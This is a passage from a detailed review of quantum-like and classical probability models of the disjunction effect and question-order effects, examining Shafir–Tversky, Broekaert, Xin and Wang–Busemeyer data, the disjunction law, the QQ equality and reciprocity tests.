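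In these models, the rate in the unknown case can't exceed the sum of the rates in the two known cases. The gamble results are within this limit, since 31% and 41% declined in the known cases, for a sum of 72%, and 64% declined in the unknown case. The 37% cooperation rate in Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma when the other player's move was unknown is too high for the models. Players cooperated in 3% and 16% of games in the two known cases, so the limit is 19%, or 16% with equal weights.

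Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's disjunction law gives the same maximum of 19% for players who all obey the sure-thing principle. Models of this type can therefore produce a disjunction effect only when the group percentages are also compatible with everyone obeying the principle. They cannot reproduce the original Prisoner's Dilemma result, which is the strongest group evidence that people violate the principle.

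Andrei Khrennikov encountered the same problem using a different method. In *Quantum-like Description of Probabilistic Data from Shafir-Tversky Experiments* (2007), he calculated the interference coefficient, which should equal the cosine of the phase. The gamble gave ordinary values, but one of the two coefficients for the Prisoner's Dilemma was larger than 1 (about 4 with equal weights), which is impossible for a cosine. He called this "hyperbolic" interference and presented it as a discovery, but it is equally a sign that the ordinary quantum rules do not fit these data.

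### How the published fits compare with the data

Pothos and Busemeyer fitted their model to the average of four Prisoner's Dilemma experiments: the original, Croson's, one by Li and Taplin (2002), and one reported in *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006). That paper also presents an earlier belief-action model with four parameters. The table gives cooperation rates and the limit calculated from the two known cases. Croson's "known" rates come from players who predicted the other player's move instead of learning it.

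| Data or model | Other defected | Other cooperated | Unknown | Highest rate allowed when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, data | 3% | 16% | 37% | 19% |
| 2006 experiment, data | 9% | 16% | 34% | 25% |
| 2006 model, fitted to that experiment | 12% | 19% | 31% | 31% |
| Li and Taplin, data | 17% | 34% | 40% | 51% |
| Croson, data | 33% | 68% | 70% | 100% |
| Average of the four experiments | 16% | 34% | 45% | 50% |
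| 2009 model, fitted to the average | 19% | 35% | 43% | 54% |

Two of the four experiments break the limit, but the average of all four does not. The 2009 model's rates are within three points of Li and Taplin's but far from those of the other three experiments. No choice of parameters could make the model fit the original experiment or the 2006 one.

The 2006 model has four adjustable parameters and only three percentages to match, yet it misses each of them by three points. Its fitted rates are exactly at the limit, since 12% plus 19% is 31%, so the fit evidently came as close to the data as the model's structure allowed. The model matches all three percentages exactly for the gamble, where the data are within the limit, but this is weak evidence for it because it has more parameters than percentages to match.

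### Ways around the limit

A model can avoid this limit by dropping one of the proof's assumptions. The states for the two known conditions could overlap instead of being perpendicular. If the size of their overlap is s, the maximum rises to (p(d) + p(c)) / (1 − s), and reaching the original experiment's 37% cooperation requires an s of at least 0.49. At s = 0.49, the Born rule gives a player who knows that the opponent defected about a 24% chance of testing as one who knows that the opponent cooperated. A model could also use a different evolution for the unknown condition, but this adds at least one parameter that affects only the unknown rate, so the model would fit that rate rather than predict it.

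A third explanation uses quantum-like Bayesian networks. An ordinary Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. In *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, Catarina Moreira and Andreas Wichert replace those probabilities with complex amplitudes. When a variable such as the opponent's move is unknown, the network adds the amplitudes for its possible values, then squares the magnitude of the sum. The results for the different answers may not add up to one, so the network rescales them.

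Rescaling removes the limit. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with equal weights, a phase of zero gives cooperating a weight of 0.164, and a phase of about 134 degrees gives defecting a weight of 0.280. Dividing each by their total gives the observed 37% and 63%. But each answer now has its own phase, and the number of phases grows quickly as a network gains variables. Moreira and Wichert therefore set the phases with a rule based on the similarity between vectors, instead of fitting each one freely. This makes prediction possible, provided the rule stays the same from one experiment to the next. They also tried classical networks with hidden variables, which, according to Nasu and Maruyama, could match the Prisoner's Dilemma data too but needed an increasingly complicated hidden structure.

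### The large gamble experiment

Broekaert and colleagues tested the gamble much more rigorously. They suspected that earlier results had varied because the effect depends on the stakes, the order of the questions and people's attitudes to risk. In a first experiment, they mixed the three versions at random for 94 people and found no disjunction effect at any stake. In the main experiment, they collected complete answers from 1,119 online workers and analysed those from the 822 who passed two hidden attention checks. All the winnings and losses were imaginary.

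Each person decided whether to accept 15 second-round gambles, five after a win, five after a loss and five with the first result unknown. The stakes ranged from winning $50 or losing $25 to winning $400 or losing $200. 407 people were randomly assigned to receive the known-result gambles as a block before the unknown ones, and the other 415 received the unknown ones first. Everyone also decided whether to accept ten one-off gambles, which measured risk aversion. The 393 people who accepted all ten formed the "less risk averse" group, and the other 429 formed the "more risk averse" group.

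Block order turned out to matter a great deal. When the unknown gambles came first, people accepted them more often than either kind of known gamble. The researchers call this reversal of the disjunction effect an inflation effect, and it was highly significant. When the known gambles came first, the unknown rate for the whole sample lay between the two known rates. At the original stakes of $200 and $100, their counts of individual answers give these acceptance rates:

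| Block order | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gambles first | 60% | 73% | 67% |
| Unknown gambles first | 58% | 65% | 70% |

Most of this came from the more risk-averse group. Its members showed clear inflation when the unknown gambles came first, and a small disjunction effect when the known gambles came first (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after a correction for tied scores). Less risk-averse people showed no significant effect of either kind. These results support the inflation effect well but provide only marginal evidence for the classic disjunction effect. At the original stakes, only 8% of people in one order and 7% in the other showed the pattern that Tversky and Shafir emphasised, which is accepting the gamble after both a win and a loss but declining it when the result is unknown.

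Order may not fully explain inflation. Tversky and Shafir had seen it in 87 people who met the unknown version just after the two known ones, on the same page, whereas in the online experiment it appeared when the unknown gambles came first. The online results also contradict Tversky and Shafir's explanation, which was based on prospect theory. That explanation cannot produce inflation, and it implies that people accept more often as the stakes rise, but the participants accepted less often.

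Broekaert and colleagues then compared three models, each with nine parameters to fit 30 acceptance rates. The first was a logistic model, which turns a weighted mixture of the utilities after a win and after a loss directly into a probability. The others were a Markov model and a quantum-like model, both with belief-action states like those of Pothos and Busemeyer. In all three, the other gambles in a block could blur what people had read about the current one, and the first block could affect the second. In the quantum-like model, this carry-over is a phase between the "won" and "lost" states. The researchers fitted each model to the two risk groups separately and measured the fit with a statistic called G, for which lower is better.

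| Model | Less risk averse | More risk averse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 62.15 | 61.00 | 123.15 |
| Markov | 70.96 | 52.77 | 123.73 |
| Quantum-like | 18.96 | 23.23 | 42.19 |

The quantum-like model fits clearly better, and its advantage does not come from extra parameters, since the models have the same number. Its fit is also good in absolute terms. With 30 rates and nine parameters, a G above about 33 would normally indicate a poor fit, though this threshold is approximate when each person gives many answers. Because the blurring makes the known states overlap, the limit proved above does not apply to this model in its simple form.

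As Broekaert and colleagues note, classical constraints prevent the logistic and Markov models from producing either a disjunction effect or inflation, so these models were bound to fit worse than the quantum-like model wherever one occurred. The researchers still conclude that a satisfactory explanation requires quantum principles in at least some cases. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that the quantum-like model beats two classical models that cannot predict an unknown-condition rate outside the range of the known-condition rates.

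The quantum-like model did not predict that the effect would change direction with block order either. The researchers estimated the carry-over phase from the same answers that it helps to explain. The results also count against a universal phase of about 107 degrees. At the original stakes, the formula for playing again gives about 90 degrees when the known gambles came first and 82 degrees when the unknown ones did. If the phase depends on what people have just done, a model needs a rule for that dependence before it can predict a new experiment's result.

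## Can classical probability explain the disjunction effect?

Classical models can reproduce any percentages from a disjunction experiment, including the Prisoner's Dilemma results that the standard superposition models cannot. They can do this by assigning a separate probability of acting to people who do not know the outcome. Explaining why that probability is so low is harder, and the proposed explanations draw more on psychology than on probability theory.

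### Hearing the result changes the distribution

The argument by Gelastopoulos and Le Mens that telling people an outcome changes the probability distribution, illustrated earlier with the selective buyers, also applies to the original gamble. Among students who hear the result, the acceptance rates of 69% after a win and 59% after a loss give

P(play) = 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.64.

Among students who have not heard it, half have still won, but a result they don't know cannot influence their choice. Their probability of playing is therefore 0.36 whether they have won or lost, and

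P(play) = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.36.

The law holds in both situations. It appears to fail only if someone puts the 0.36 from the second equation on the left-hand side of the first. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens connect this mistake to a distinction from the study of causality. Conditioning on a win means selecting the cases with a win, whereas announcing the win is an intervention that can change what people do.

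Some quantum-like modellers reply that changed beliefs about the outcome cannot account for the gap. *More Causes Less Effect* argues that the law fails even if these beliefs differ between the conditions. No weighting of 69% and 59% gives 36%, but this reply allows only the weights to change. In the equations above, the conditional probabilities also change, from 0.69 and 0.59 to 0.36.

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also call the group-level drop irrelevant to the study of decision making, which goes too far. The fall from 64% to 36% is behaviour that a theory of choice should explain, even if it breaks no law of probability or rule of rationality. But their argument removes one common reason for adopting quantum-like models, though they add that the models may still be useful.

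### The disjunction law

The earlier calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which found that at least 18% of choices broke the sure-thing principle, is one case of a general rule. Let w be the share of people who would accept a gamble after a win, l the share who would accept after a loss, and u the share who accept without knowing the result. A share 1 − w would decline after a win and a share 1 − l would decline after a loss, so at most 2 − w − l would decline in at least one of the two cases. Everyone else, at least w + l − 1, would accept in both cases, and the sure-thing principle requires all of them to accept when the result is unknown.

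The principle also applies to declining. Anyone who would decline in both known cases must decline in the unknown case, so everyone who accepts in the unknown case must accept in at least one of the known ones. At most w + l of the population does so. If everyone obeys the principle, then

w + l − 1 ≤ u ≤ w + l.

This is the disjunction law. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens also prove that no stricter test is possible with group percentages alone. Whenever three percentages satisfy the law, some population that fully obeys the sure-thing principle would produce them. For the original gamble, their construction gives this population:

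| Share of people | After a win | After a loss | Result unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | accept | accept | accept |
| 33% | accept | decline | decline |
| 23% | decline | accept | decline |
| 8% | decline | decline | decline |

The rows add up to the observed 69%, 59% and 36%, and nobody breaks the principle. The real students did not fit this table, because 41% of them accepted in both known cases. We can see this only from their individual answers.

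We can also apply the law to newer data. In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin and colleagues (2026) had 72 students play 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, supposedly against anonymous opponents, who did not exist. Each student played 50 rounds knowing the opponent had defected, 50 knowing the opponent had cooperated, and 50 without knowing the opponent's choice. The table below lists this experiment with earlier ones, giving the rates of accepting the gambles, buying the holiday, and defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The "floor" is the lowest rate in the unknown condition that is possible if everyone obeys the principle.

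| Experiment | Known outcomes | Floor | Unknown outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, same people | 69% and 59% | 28% | 36% |
| Gamble, separate groups | 69% and 57% | 26% | 38% |
| Hawaii holiday | 54% and 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky | 97% and 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2006 repetition | 91% and 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Li and Taplin | 83% and 66% | 49% | 60% |
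| Prisoner's Dilemma, Xin and colleagues | 80% and 70% | 50% | 64% |

Only two experiments fall below the floor. They are also the two that the standard superposition models cannot fit, because those models have the same floor. In the 2026 experiment, defection dropped from 70% to 64% (p < 0.001), which confirms that people defect less when they do not know the opponent's move. But 64% is far above the floor, so the group percentages do not show that anyone broke the sure-thing principle. Since each student made 50 choices in every condition, applying the law to each student's own rates would be a stronger test.

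The 81% floor needs careful interpretation because Shafir and Tversky's rates pool several games from each of 80 people. The 18-point shortfall is a share of choices, not of people, so a minority of players could account for much of it. Choices by the same person also tend to be similar, which makes the sampling error larger than it would be if every choice were independent.

Random mistakes are not a good explanation for the shortfall. If every player obeys the principle but makes the opposite choice by mistake with probability e in all three conditions, the highest cooperation rate that could be observed in the unknown condition falls from 19% to 19% minus e. The actual rate was 37%. To explain this result, mistakes would have to be much more common when the opponent's move is unknown, and that difference would itself need explaining.

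### People who are not sure what to expect

Nasu and Maruyama agree that the law of total probability holds if "the opponent defects" refers to what the opponent really did. But they point out that the law then becomes a trivial identity, like 0.36 = 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.36 above, and places no useful constraint on how people decide. They therefore treat the event as the participant's expectation that the opponent will defect.

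On this reading, the usual argument against classical probability depends on the hidden assumption mentioned earlier, that people who expect a move act as if they knew of it. Under this assumption, players who expect defection defect 97% of the time, like players who were told of it, and players who expect cooperation defect 84% of the time, like players who were told of that. It also assumes that no player is unsure.

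Nasu and Maruyama instead give each player a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly they expect the opponent to defect. They divide this range into intervals and apply the law of total probability to all of them. The told conditions determine the defection rates only at the two ends of the range. A division into three groups is enough to reproduce Shafir and Tversky's result:

| Expectation | Share of players | Defection rate | Contribution to the total |
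|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain of cooperation | 10% | 84% | 8.4% |
| Unsure | 80% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Almost certain of defection | 10% | 97% | 9.7% |
| **All players** | **100%** | | **63.0%** |

The group sizes here are invented, and the middle group's defection rate depends on them. With these sizes, the rate is (0.63 − 0.084 − 0.097) / 0.8 = 0.561. If each end group instead contained a quarter of the players, the rate would have to be 0.355.

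Nasu and Maruyama prove that this method works for any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, because making the two end groups small enough always leaves a possible rate for the middle group. The classical model can therefore match any such rates that a quantum-like model produces. The standard superposition models are less flexible on these three percentages, since they cannot give a defection rate below 81% in this experiment.

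### What does a model that fits everything explain?

The theorem disproves the claim that no classical model can produce the disjunction effect, but it does little to explain why the effect happens. The model would fit just as well if players who did not know the opponent's move had defected 5% of the time, or 99%. The example above uses three free parameters, two group sizes and a defection rate, to reproduce a single observed percentage. Tull and Ozawa give an even simpler classical model, a three-state Markov model, which has the same weakness because it fits any disjunction data.

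The three-group model also restates the disjunction effect as a difference between groups without explaining it. Both end groups defect more than 63% of the time, so the middle group must defect less than that. The model doesn't explain why people who are unsure cooperate more than people who are certain either way. It adds even less in the gamble. Everyone knows that the chance of having won is one half, so presumably everyone belongs in the middle group, and the model simply assigns that group the observed 36%.

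The players in the three-group model obey classical probability, but they are not rational by Savage's standard either. At least 18% of their choices break the sure-thing principle, because the disjunction law applies to any population with these percentages.

Experimenters could still test the model by measuring how often players with intermediate expectations defect. Nasu and Maruyama note that existing experiments do not report these rates. Croson's experiments suggest that asking players what they expect can alter their choices, but an experimenter could instead tell them that the opponent comes from a group in which a certain share defected, and vary that share. The results would support the model if defection fell at intermediate shares, and if those rates, combined with a separate measurement of people's expectations, predicted how often players defect when told nothing about the opponent.

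### Why might uncertainty change people's choices?

On Tversky and Shafir's reason-based account, a gambler who does not know the result lacks a definite reason to play. Quantum-like modellers have described the same situation as interference. Widdows and colleagues quote Busemeyer and Bruza's comment on the unknown condition: "Somehow these two good reasons cancel out to produce no reason at all!" But on the reason-based account the reasons need not cancel, because they are different and the gambler does not know which one applies.

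The reason-based account also correctly predicted that the effect would disappear when the researchers added $400 to both first-round outcomes. A model with a freely adjustable phase, or a middle group with a freely adjustable rate, could fit this result afterwards but would not have predicted it. However, the reason-based account does not predict the size of the effect, and the gamble result it was designed to explain has often failed to replicate.

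For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky proposed that people who do not know the opponent's move are reluctant to think through each possibility, so they can miss that defecting pays more whatever the opponent does. Li and Taplin proposed a rival theory, "equate-to-differentiate", in which players who do not know the opponent's move pay less attention to differences between their own payoffs and more to differences between the opponent's, which favours cooperation. Croson found that players defected more often after predicting the opponent's move. This fits Shafir and Tversky's explanation well, because predicting the move prompts players to consider the possibilities.

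A third possibility is wishful thinking, in which players expect their opponents to choose as they do. This affects whether the players should be judged irrational, because the sure-thing principle assumes that a person's action does not affect the unknown event. A player who believes that cooperating makes the opponent more likely to cooperate may be wrong about the game, but given that belief, cooperating need not violate the principle.

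Xin and colleagues tried to separate these influences by measuring response times as well as choices. They fitted a drift diffusion model, a classical random process in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of two responses. The model's starting point represents an initial leaning towards one response, and its drift rate represents how strongly the evidence then favours one response.

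The drift towards defection was weaker when the opponent's move was unknown than in either known condition. This fits both reluctance to think and equate-to-differentiate, so it does not favour either explanation. The starting point was equally favourable to cooperation when the move was unknown and when the opponent had cooperated, but closer to defection when the opponent had defected. The thresholds did not differ, which suggests that the players were not simply more cautious under uncertainty.

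Changes in these quantities accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between students in how much their defection rates changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers estimated the quantities from the same choices. Still, response times provide information that three percentages cannot, and they suggest that not knowing the opponent's move weakens people's considered preference for defection.

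The effect also varied with how much the students cared about other people's payoffs, which the researchers had measured at least a week earlier. Among the 12 most selfish students, the defection rate when the other player's move was unknown lay between the rates when it was known to be defection or cooperation. Among the 48 in the middle group, it was 18 percentage points lower than against a known defector and 7 points lower than against a known cooperator. The 12 most prosocial students showed a similar pattern, though with so few people the 7-point difference could have been chance. A single phase for the whole population would hide these differences.

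### Markov models in which uncertainty matters

The Markov model that Pothos and Busemeyer rejected earlier must give an average in the unknown condition because the same linear equation applies whether or not people know the outcome. Other classical models drop that restriction. *An evidential Markov decision making model* (He and Jiang, 2017) adds a state for hesitating people. *A More Realistic Markov Process Model for Explaining the Disjunction Effect* (Xin, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lets the decision process depend on how uncertain a player is.

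Their model has the same four combinations of belief and intended action as the quantum-like belief-action model, and the same two influences, payoffs and cognitive dissonance. But here dissonance can change a player's intended action to match their belief, as well as the belief to match the action. The balance between the two influences depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the four combinations.

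A player who has been told the opponent's move starts with two equally likely states, or 1 bit of entropy, while a player who has not been told starts with four, or 2 bits. From these values, Xin and colleagues' formula gives payoffs an initial weight of about 15% for the first player and 1% for the second, and gives dissonance the rest. The entropy usually falls as the player moves towards a decision, so payoffs gain weight, and the process runs until the probabilities stop changing.

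This explains how the disjunction effect can arise without interference. When a player knows that the opponent has defected, payoffs and dissonance both favour defection. When the player knows that the opponent has cooperated, dissonance favours cooperation, but payoffs have more influence than they would under full uncertainty. When the move is unknown, dissonance dominates at first and pushes players equally towards "expect defection and defect" and "expect cooperation and cooperate", which raises the cooperation rate.

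Xin and colleagues fitted their Markov model and the quantum-like belief-action model to several Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. The Markov model had smaller errors on most of them, and usually also scored better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The quantum-like model fitted Shafir and Tversky's experiment and the 2006 repetition poorly, as expected, because both results exceed its limit.

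They also checked which patterns each model could produce as its parameters varied. With most settings, the Markov model gave one of the two orderings of defection rates that they regard as common in experiments. In both orderings, players defect most when they know the other player has defected. The defection rate when the other player's move is unknown is either the lowest of the three or between the other two. Over a large part of its parameter range, the quantum-like model gave orderings that they say no experiment has found. This counts in favour of the Markov model, because a model that allows fewer unobserved patterns is easier to prove wrong.

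They share the earlier objection to the quantum-like model that dissonance should not make people disbelieve what they have just read, and this objection is sound. But the model's equal probabilities of moving from one state to another and back do not show, as they claim, that it ignores differences in payoffs. Players in the model start with amplitude on both actions, and interference between those parts shifts probability towards the action with the higher payoff. In the gamble version, this process alone produced a 94% chance of playing.

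The Markov model has its own arbitrary parts. It has two adjustable parameters, but the researchers also chose the formula that converts entropy into weights, including a constant that reduces the weight on payoffs to almost zero at maximum uncertainty. They also assumed that informed players compare only two payoffs, whereas uninformed players compare all four. These assumptions are psychologically reasonable, and the weaker drift in the 2026 experiment gives them some support, but the researchers chose them with the disjunction effect in mind.

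### Hidden variables, parsimony and generalisation

The classical Bayesian networks that Moreira and Wichert tried needed increasingly complicated sets of latent variables, which represent unobserved influences such as a player's type. According to Nasu and Maruyama, no single simple network covered both the known and unknown conditions.

The law of total probability explains this. If a network represents telling a player the opponent's move by conditioning on that move, the rate when the move is unknown must be an average of the two rates when it is known, however many hidden variables the network has. To fit the data, the network has to either represent being told as a separate influence on the player or use different probabilities when the move is unknown. Either change is enough, but the modeller then has to specify how players behave under uncertainty.

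Moreira and Wichert concluded that a quantum-like network was more economical. It keeps the original diagram and adds phases instead of hidden variables. *QuLBIT* (Moreira, Hammes and colleagues, 2020) shows how this works for Shafir and Tversky's experiment. Using the same phase of about 161 degrees for both answers gives a defection rate close to the observed 63%. At 90 degrees, the interference disappears and the network becomes classical.

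The quantum-like model is less simple than its parameter count suggests. In Moreira and colleagues' equations, moving the shared phase from 150 to 180 degrees changes the predicted defection rate from 78% to 8%, so one adjustable phase can fit a very wide range of results. They accept that extra parameters can fit data without explaining them, and cite rules intended to avoid fitting the phases by hand, including the similarity rule from *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*.

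A better argument for quantum-like models is that they might generalise, since the same principles are meant to cover disjunction effects, order effects and errors in judging probabilities. As with the businessman's choices, though, this is an advantage only if the same state and directions carry over between tasks.

Some advocates of quantum-like models have recognised the need for stricter tests. Tesař argued in *A quantum model of strategic decision-making explains the disjunction effect* (2020) that existing results did not allow a test free of adjustable parameters, and he designed an experiment to provide one. He concluded that his model was viable, but also found a substantial difference between women and men.

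Broekaert and colleagues' large gamble experiment could provide another test, because neither of the classical models they tried could produce a disjunction effect or its reverse. A fairer comparison would include a classical model in which uncertainty changes how people weigh their payoffs, such as Xin and colleagues' model. Researchers could fit quantum-like and classical models to the data for some of the stakes and compare their predictions for the rest. The effect's reversal with block order would be especially informative, because neither a fixed phase nor a general tendency to think less under uncertainty predicts it.

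## How do quantum-like models explain question-order effects?

Researchers who model the disjunction effect usually estimate the interference from the same percentages it is supposed to explain. Order effects allow a stricter test, because the basic quantum-like model makes a prediction with no adjustable parameters about how people answer two yes-no questions asked in each order. Results from dozens of opinion polls match this prediction. But the model also implies that people will often contradict themselves when asked the same question again later, which is much less plausible.

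### The Clinton–Gore poll

In September 1997, Gallup asked half of a sample of 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Vice President Al Gore was. The other half answered the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) analysed the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions.

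| Answers | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

The share answering yes to both questions was about seven points higher when the Gore question came first, a difference of roughly two standard errors. Each person answered in only one order, so the poll does not show which individuals would have answered differently in the other.

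David Moore used this poll in a 2002 review of order effects. Among all respondents, 50% trusted Clinton when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while trust in Gore fell from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two men shrank from 18 points to 3. Other Gallup polls in the review showed different patterns. The gap between Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole widened. People were more likely to say that many whites dislike blacks, or that many blacks dislike whites, when that question came second. Support for admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame fell for whichever player came second. An explanation of order effects therefore has to allow for changes in either direction.

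### How incompatible questions produce an order effect

Quantum-like models treat the two questions as incompatible. Wang and Busemeyer illustrate this with a two-dimensional model of an invented respondent. The "yes" direction for Gore lies at 45 degrees to the "yes" direction for Clinton. The respondent's state vector lies between them, 33 degrees from Clinton's and 12 degrees from Gore's. By the Born rule, the respondent says yes to the first question with probability 0.70 if it concerns Clinton and 0.96 if it concerns Gore.

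The first answer projects the state onto that answer's direction. The second answer is then equally likely to be yes or no, because the two questions lie at 45 degrees to each other. The probability of two yeses is 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 when the Clinton question comes first and 0.96 × 0.50 = 0.48 when the Gore question does. The starting state is closer to the Gore direction, so projecting onto that direction first preserves more of its length. Each politician's overall approval is 50% when asked about second, so the initial 26-point gap disappears. The model shows the same pattern as the poll but exaggerates it.

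*Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* describes moving from one question to the other as a shift of viewpoint. A person cannot be certain about both answers at once, and the first answer provides the context for the second. Wang and Busemeyer expect this mainly when people construct their answers on the spot. Someone who has often thought about two issues together may have a single viewpoint that covers both, so the questions become compatible and the order effect disappears. This idea is reasonable, but it needs a measure of familiarity that does not depend on the order effect itself.

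### Deriving the QQ equality

In the invented example, asking the Gore question first raises the probability of two yeses from 0.35 to 0.48 and lowers the probability of two noes from 0.15 to 0.02. The changes cancel, so the respondent gives the same answer to both questions with probability 0.50 in either order. This illustrates the QQ equality, which holds for every pair of projections.

Let A and B be the projections for "yes" to the two questions. The projections for "no" are A′ = 1 − A and B′ = 1 − B, where 1 is the operator that leaves every vector unchanged. A person in state ψ who answers A first says yes to both with a probability equal to the squared length of BAψ. Since projecting twice onto the same space has the same effect as projecting once, this equals ⟨ψ, ABAψ⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors. The probability of two noes is ⟨ψ, A′B′A′ψ⟩ in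 the same way. Multiplying out gives

A′B′A′ = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA.

Adding ABA for the two yeses leaves

ABA + A′B′A′ = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B does not change the right-hand side, so the total probability of giving the same answer to both questions cannot depend on the order.

The derivation does not depend on the state ψ, so the equality holds for every state, in any number of dimensions and at any angle between the questions. It also holds for a population in which the state, dimensions and angle vary from person to person, because averaging the probabilities of people who each satisfy the equality preserves it. Researchers can test it on raw percentages without fitting any parameters. Wang and Busemeyer write it equivalently as an equality between the probabilities of giving different answers to the two questions in each order. They note that Gerd Niestegge had derived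 it independently in 2008 for other purposes.

Wang and Busemeyer's own derivation uses an index of how similar the two "yes" answers are. With the other probabilities held fixed, a higher index means that agreement falls more, or rises less, when a question comes second. The size of each question's order effect gives a separate estimate of the index. Under the model, the two estimates must match, and for the poll they are 0.840 and 0.842. The index is estimated from the same answers that show the Clinton–Gore effect, so it does not predict the direction of that effect. The only prediction is that the two estimates match, which is another form of the QQ equality.

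### Testing the equality on surveys

The derivation assumes that only the first answer changes a person's state between the questions. Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on Moore's four polls and on two laboratory experiments, each with 224 usable participants.

| Questions | Same answer, first order | Same answer, reverse order | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
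| Clinton and Gore | 77.9% | 77.6% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gingrich and Dole | 59.7% | 59.4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Racial hostility, poll | 82.1% | 80.2% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | 64.7% | 72.2% | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women, laboratory | 79.7% | 84.0% | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Rose and Jackson | 65.8% | 81.0% | 15.1 | 5.3 |

The agreement in the first two polls is closer than we would expect even if the model were correct, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of about three points in samples of this size. The laboratory experiments are weaker tests because their groups were so small that a true deviation of several points could go undetected.

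The Rose–Jackson poll clearly breaks the equality. Wang and Busemeyer explain that Gallup preceded each question with background information, such as the charges that Rose had gambled on baseball. People who answered the Rose question first therefore learned about Jackson between their two answers, which violates the derivation's assumption. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) argues in response that the background could count as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two longer questions with nothing in between, and the equality should hold.

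Wang and Busemeyer's explanation is mathematically consistent despite this objection. If a question gives people information that changes their state, asking it does more than project the state, so the equality no longer follows. But most questions remind people of something, so researchers who want to use the equality as a test need to decide which questions count as informative before they see the answers.

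The largest test is in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which examined 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 participants each. The Pew Research Center conducted 66 of them between 2001 and 2011, and the other four were Gallup polls. The paper found strong support for the equality. According to Inside Science, the equality held in every survey that asked the two questions back to back and failed, as the researchers had predicted, in a survey that inserted a third question between them.

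This result is impressive because nothing in the model could be adjusted to fit the surveys. But the 70 surveys are less varied than their number suggests. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016) lists the questions from these surveys and two laboratory experiments. Of the 72 data sets, 26 ask about the president's performance and satisfaction with the country, and 15 ask about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. At least seven show no significant order effect. A survey without an order effect satisfies the equality automatically, so it provides no evidence for the quantum-like explanation. The median data set has 741 people, which is enough to detect large deviations from the equality but not small ones.

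### The simplest models fail a stricter test

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues derived further equations for non-degenerate models, in which a single direction represents each answer, as in the invented example. In a degenerate model, a plane or a larger space represents an answer.

In a non-degenerate model, anyone who has just said yes to A is in the same state, a, whatever they thought before. Anyone who has just said yes to B is in state b. The probability of moving from a to b is |⟨b, a⟩|², and the probability of moving from b to a has the same value. Physicists call this symmetry the law of reciprocity. Because the probabilities of yes and no add up to one, applying the law to all the answers gives

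P(B yes | A yes) = P(A yes | B yes) = P(B no | A no) = P(A no | B no).

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues call these the Grand Reciprocity equations. All four probabilities are 0.50 in the invented example, but they range from 62% to 92% in the Clinton–Gore poll. Of those who first said yes to Clinton, 92% then said yes to Gore, and of those who first said yes to Gore, 74% then said yes to Clinton. Of those who first said no to Clinton, 62% then said no to Gore, and of those who first said no to Gore, 89% then said no to Clinton. So although the poll satisfies the QQ equality almost perfectly, its results cannot come from a single pair of tilted directions.

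The researchers compared the four probabilities pair by pair in all 72 data sets, with a strict correction for the six comparisons. The equations failed in 65 data sets. The seven that passed showed no order effect, so a classical model with no order effect could describe them just as well. The equations also failed for data from a study of ambiguous pictures by Elio Conte and colleagues (2009), although it had only 52 and 64 students in the two orders. This failure matters more for Conte and colleagues because they had proposed only a non-degenerate model.

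Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, reply that models with one direction per answer are toy models used for drawing diagrams, and that working models use more dimensions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out these larger models, which are called degenerate. They ask modellers to justify each extra dimension, for example by finding more elementary questions that separate the states within a broad "yes". They also suspect that degenerate models obey further equations that nobody has yet tested.

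Differences between people could also explain the failures. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that their equations still hold if the directions are tilted differently for each person. This is true if a researcher calculates the four probabilities for each person and takes a simple average. For each first answer, a poll instead gives more weight to the people who were more likely to give it. Suppose that half the population always says yes to both questions. For the other half, the two questions' directions are 45 degrees apart, and there is an even chance of a yes to the first. Everyone fits a non-degenerate model, but in the whole group, 83% of those who say yes to the first question also say yes to the second, while only 50% of those who say no to the first also say no to the second.

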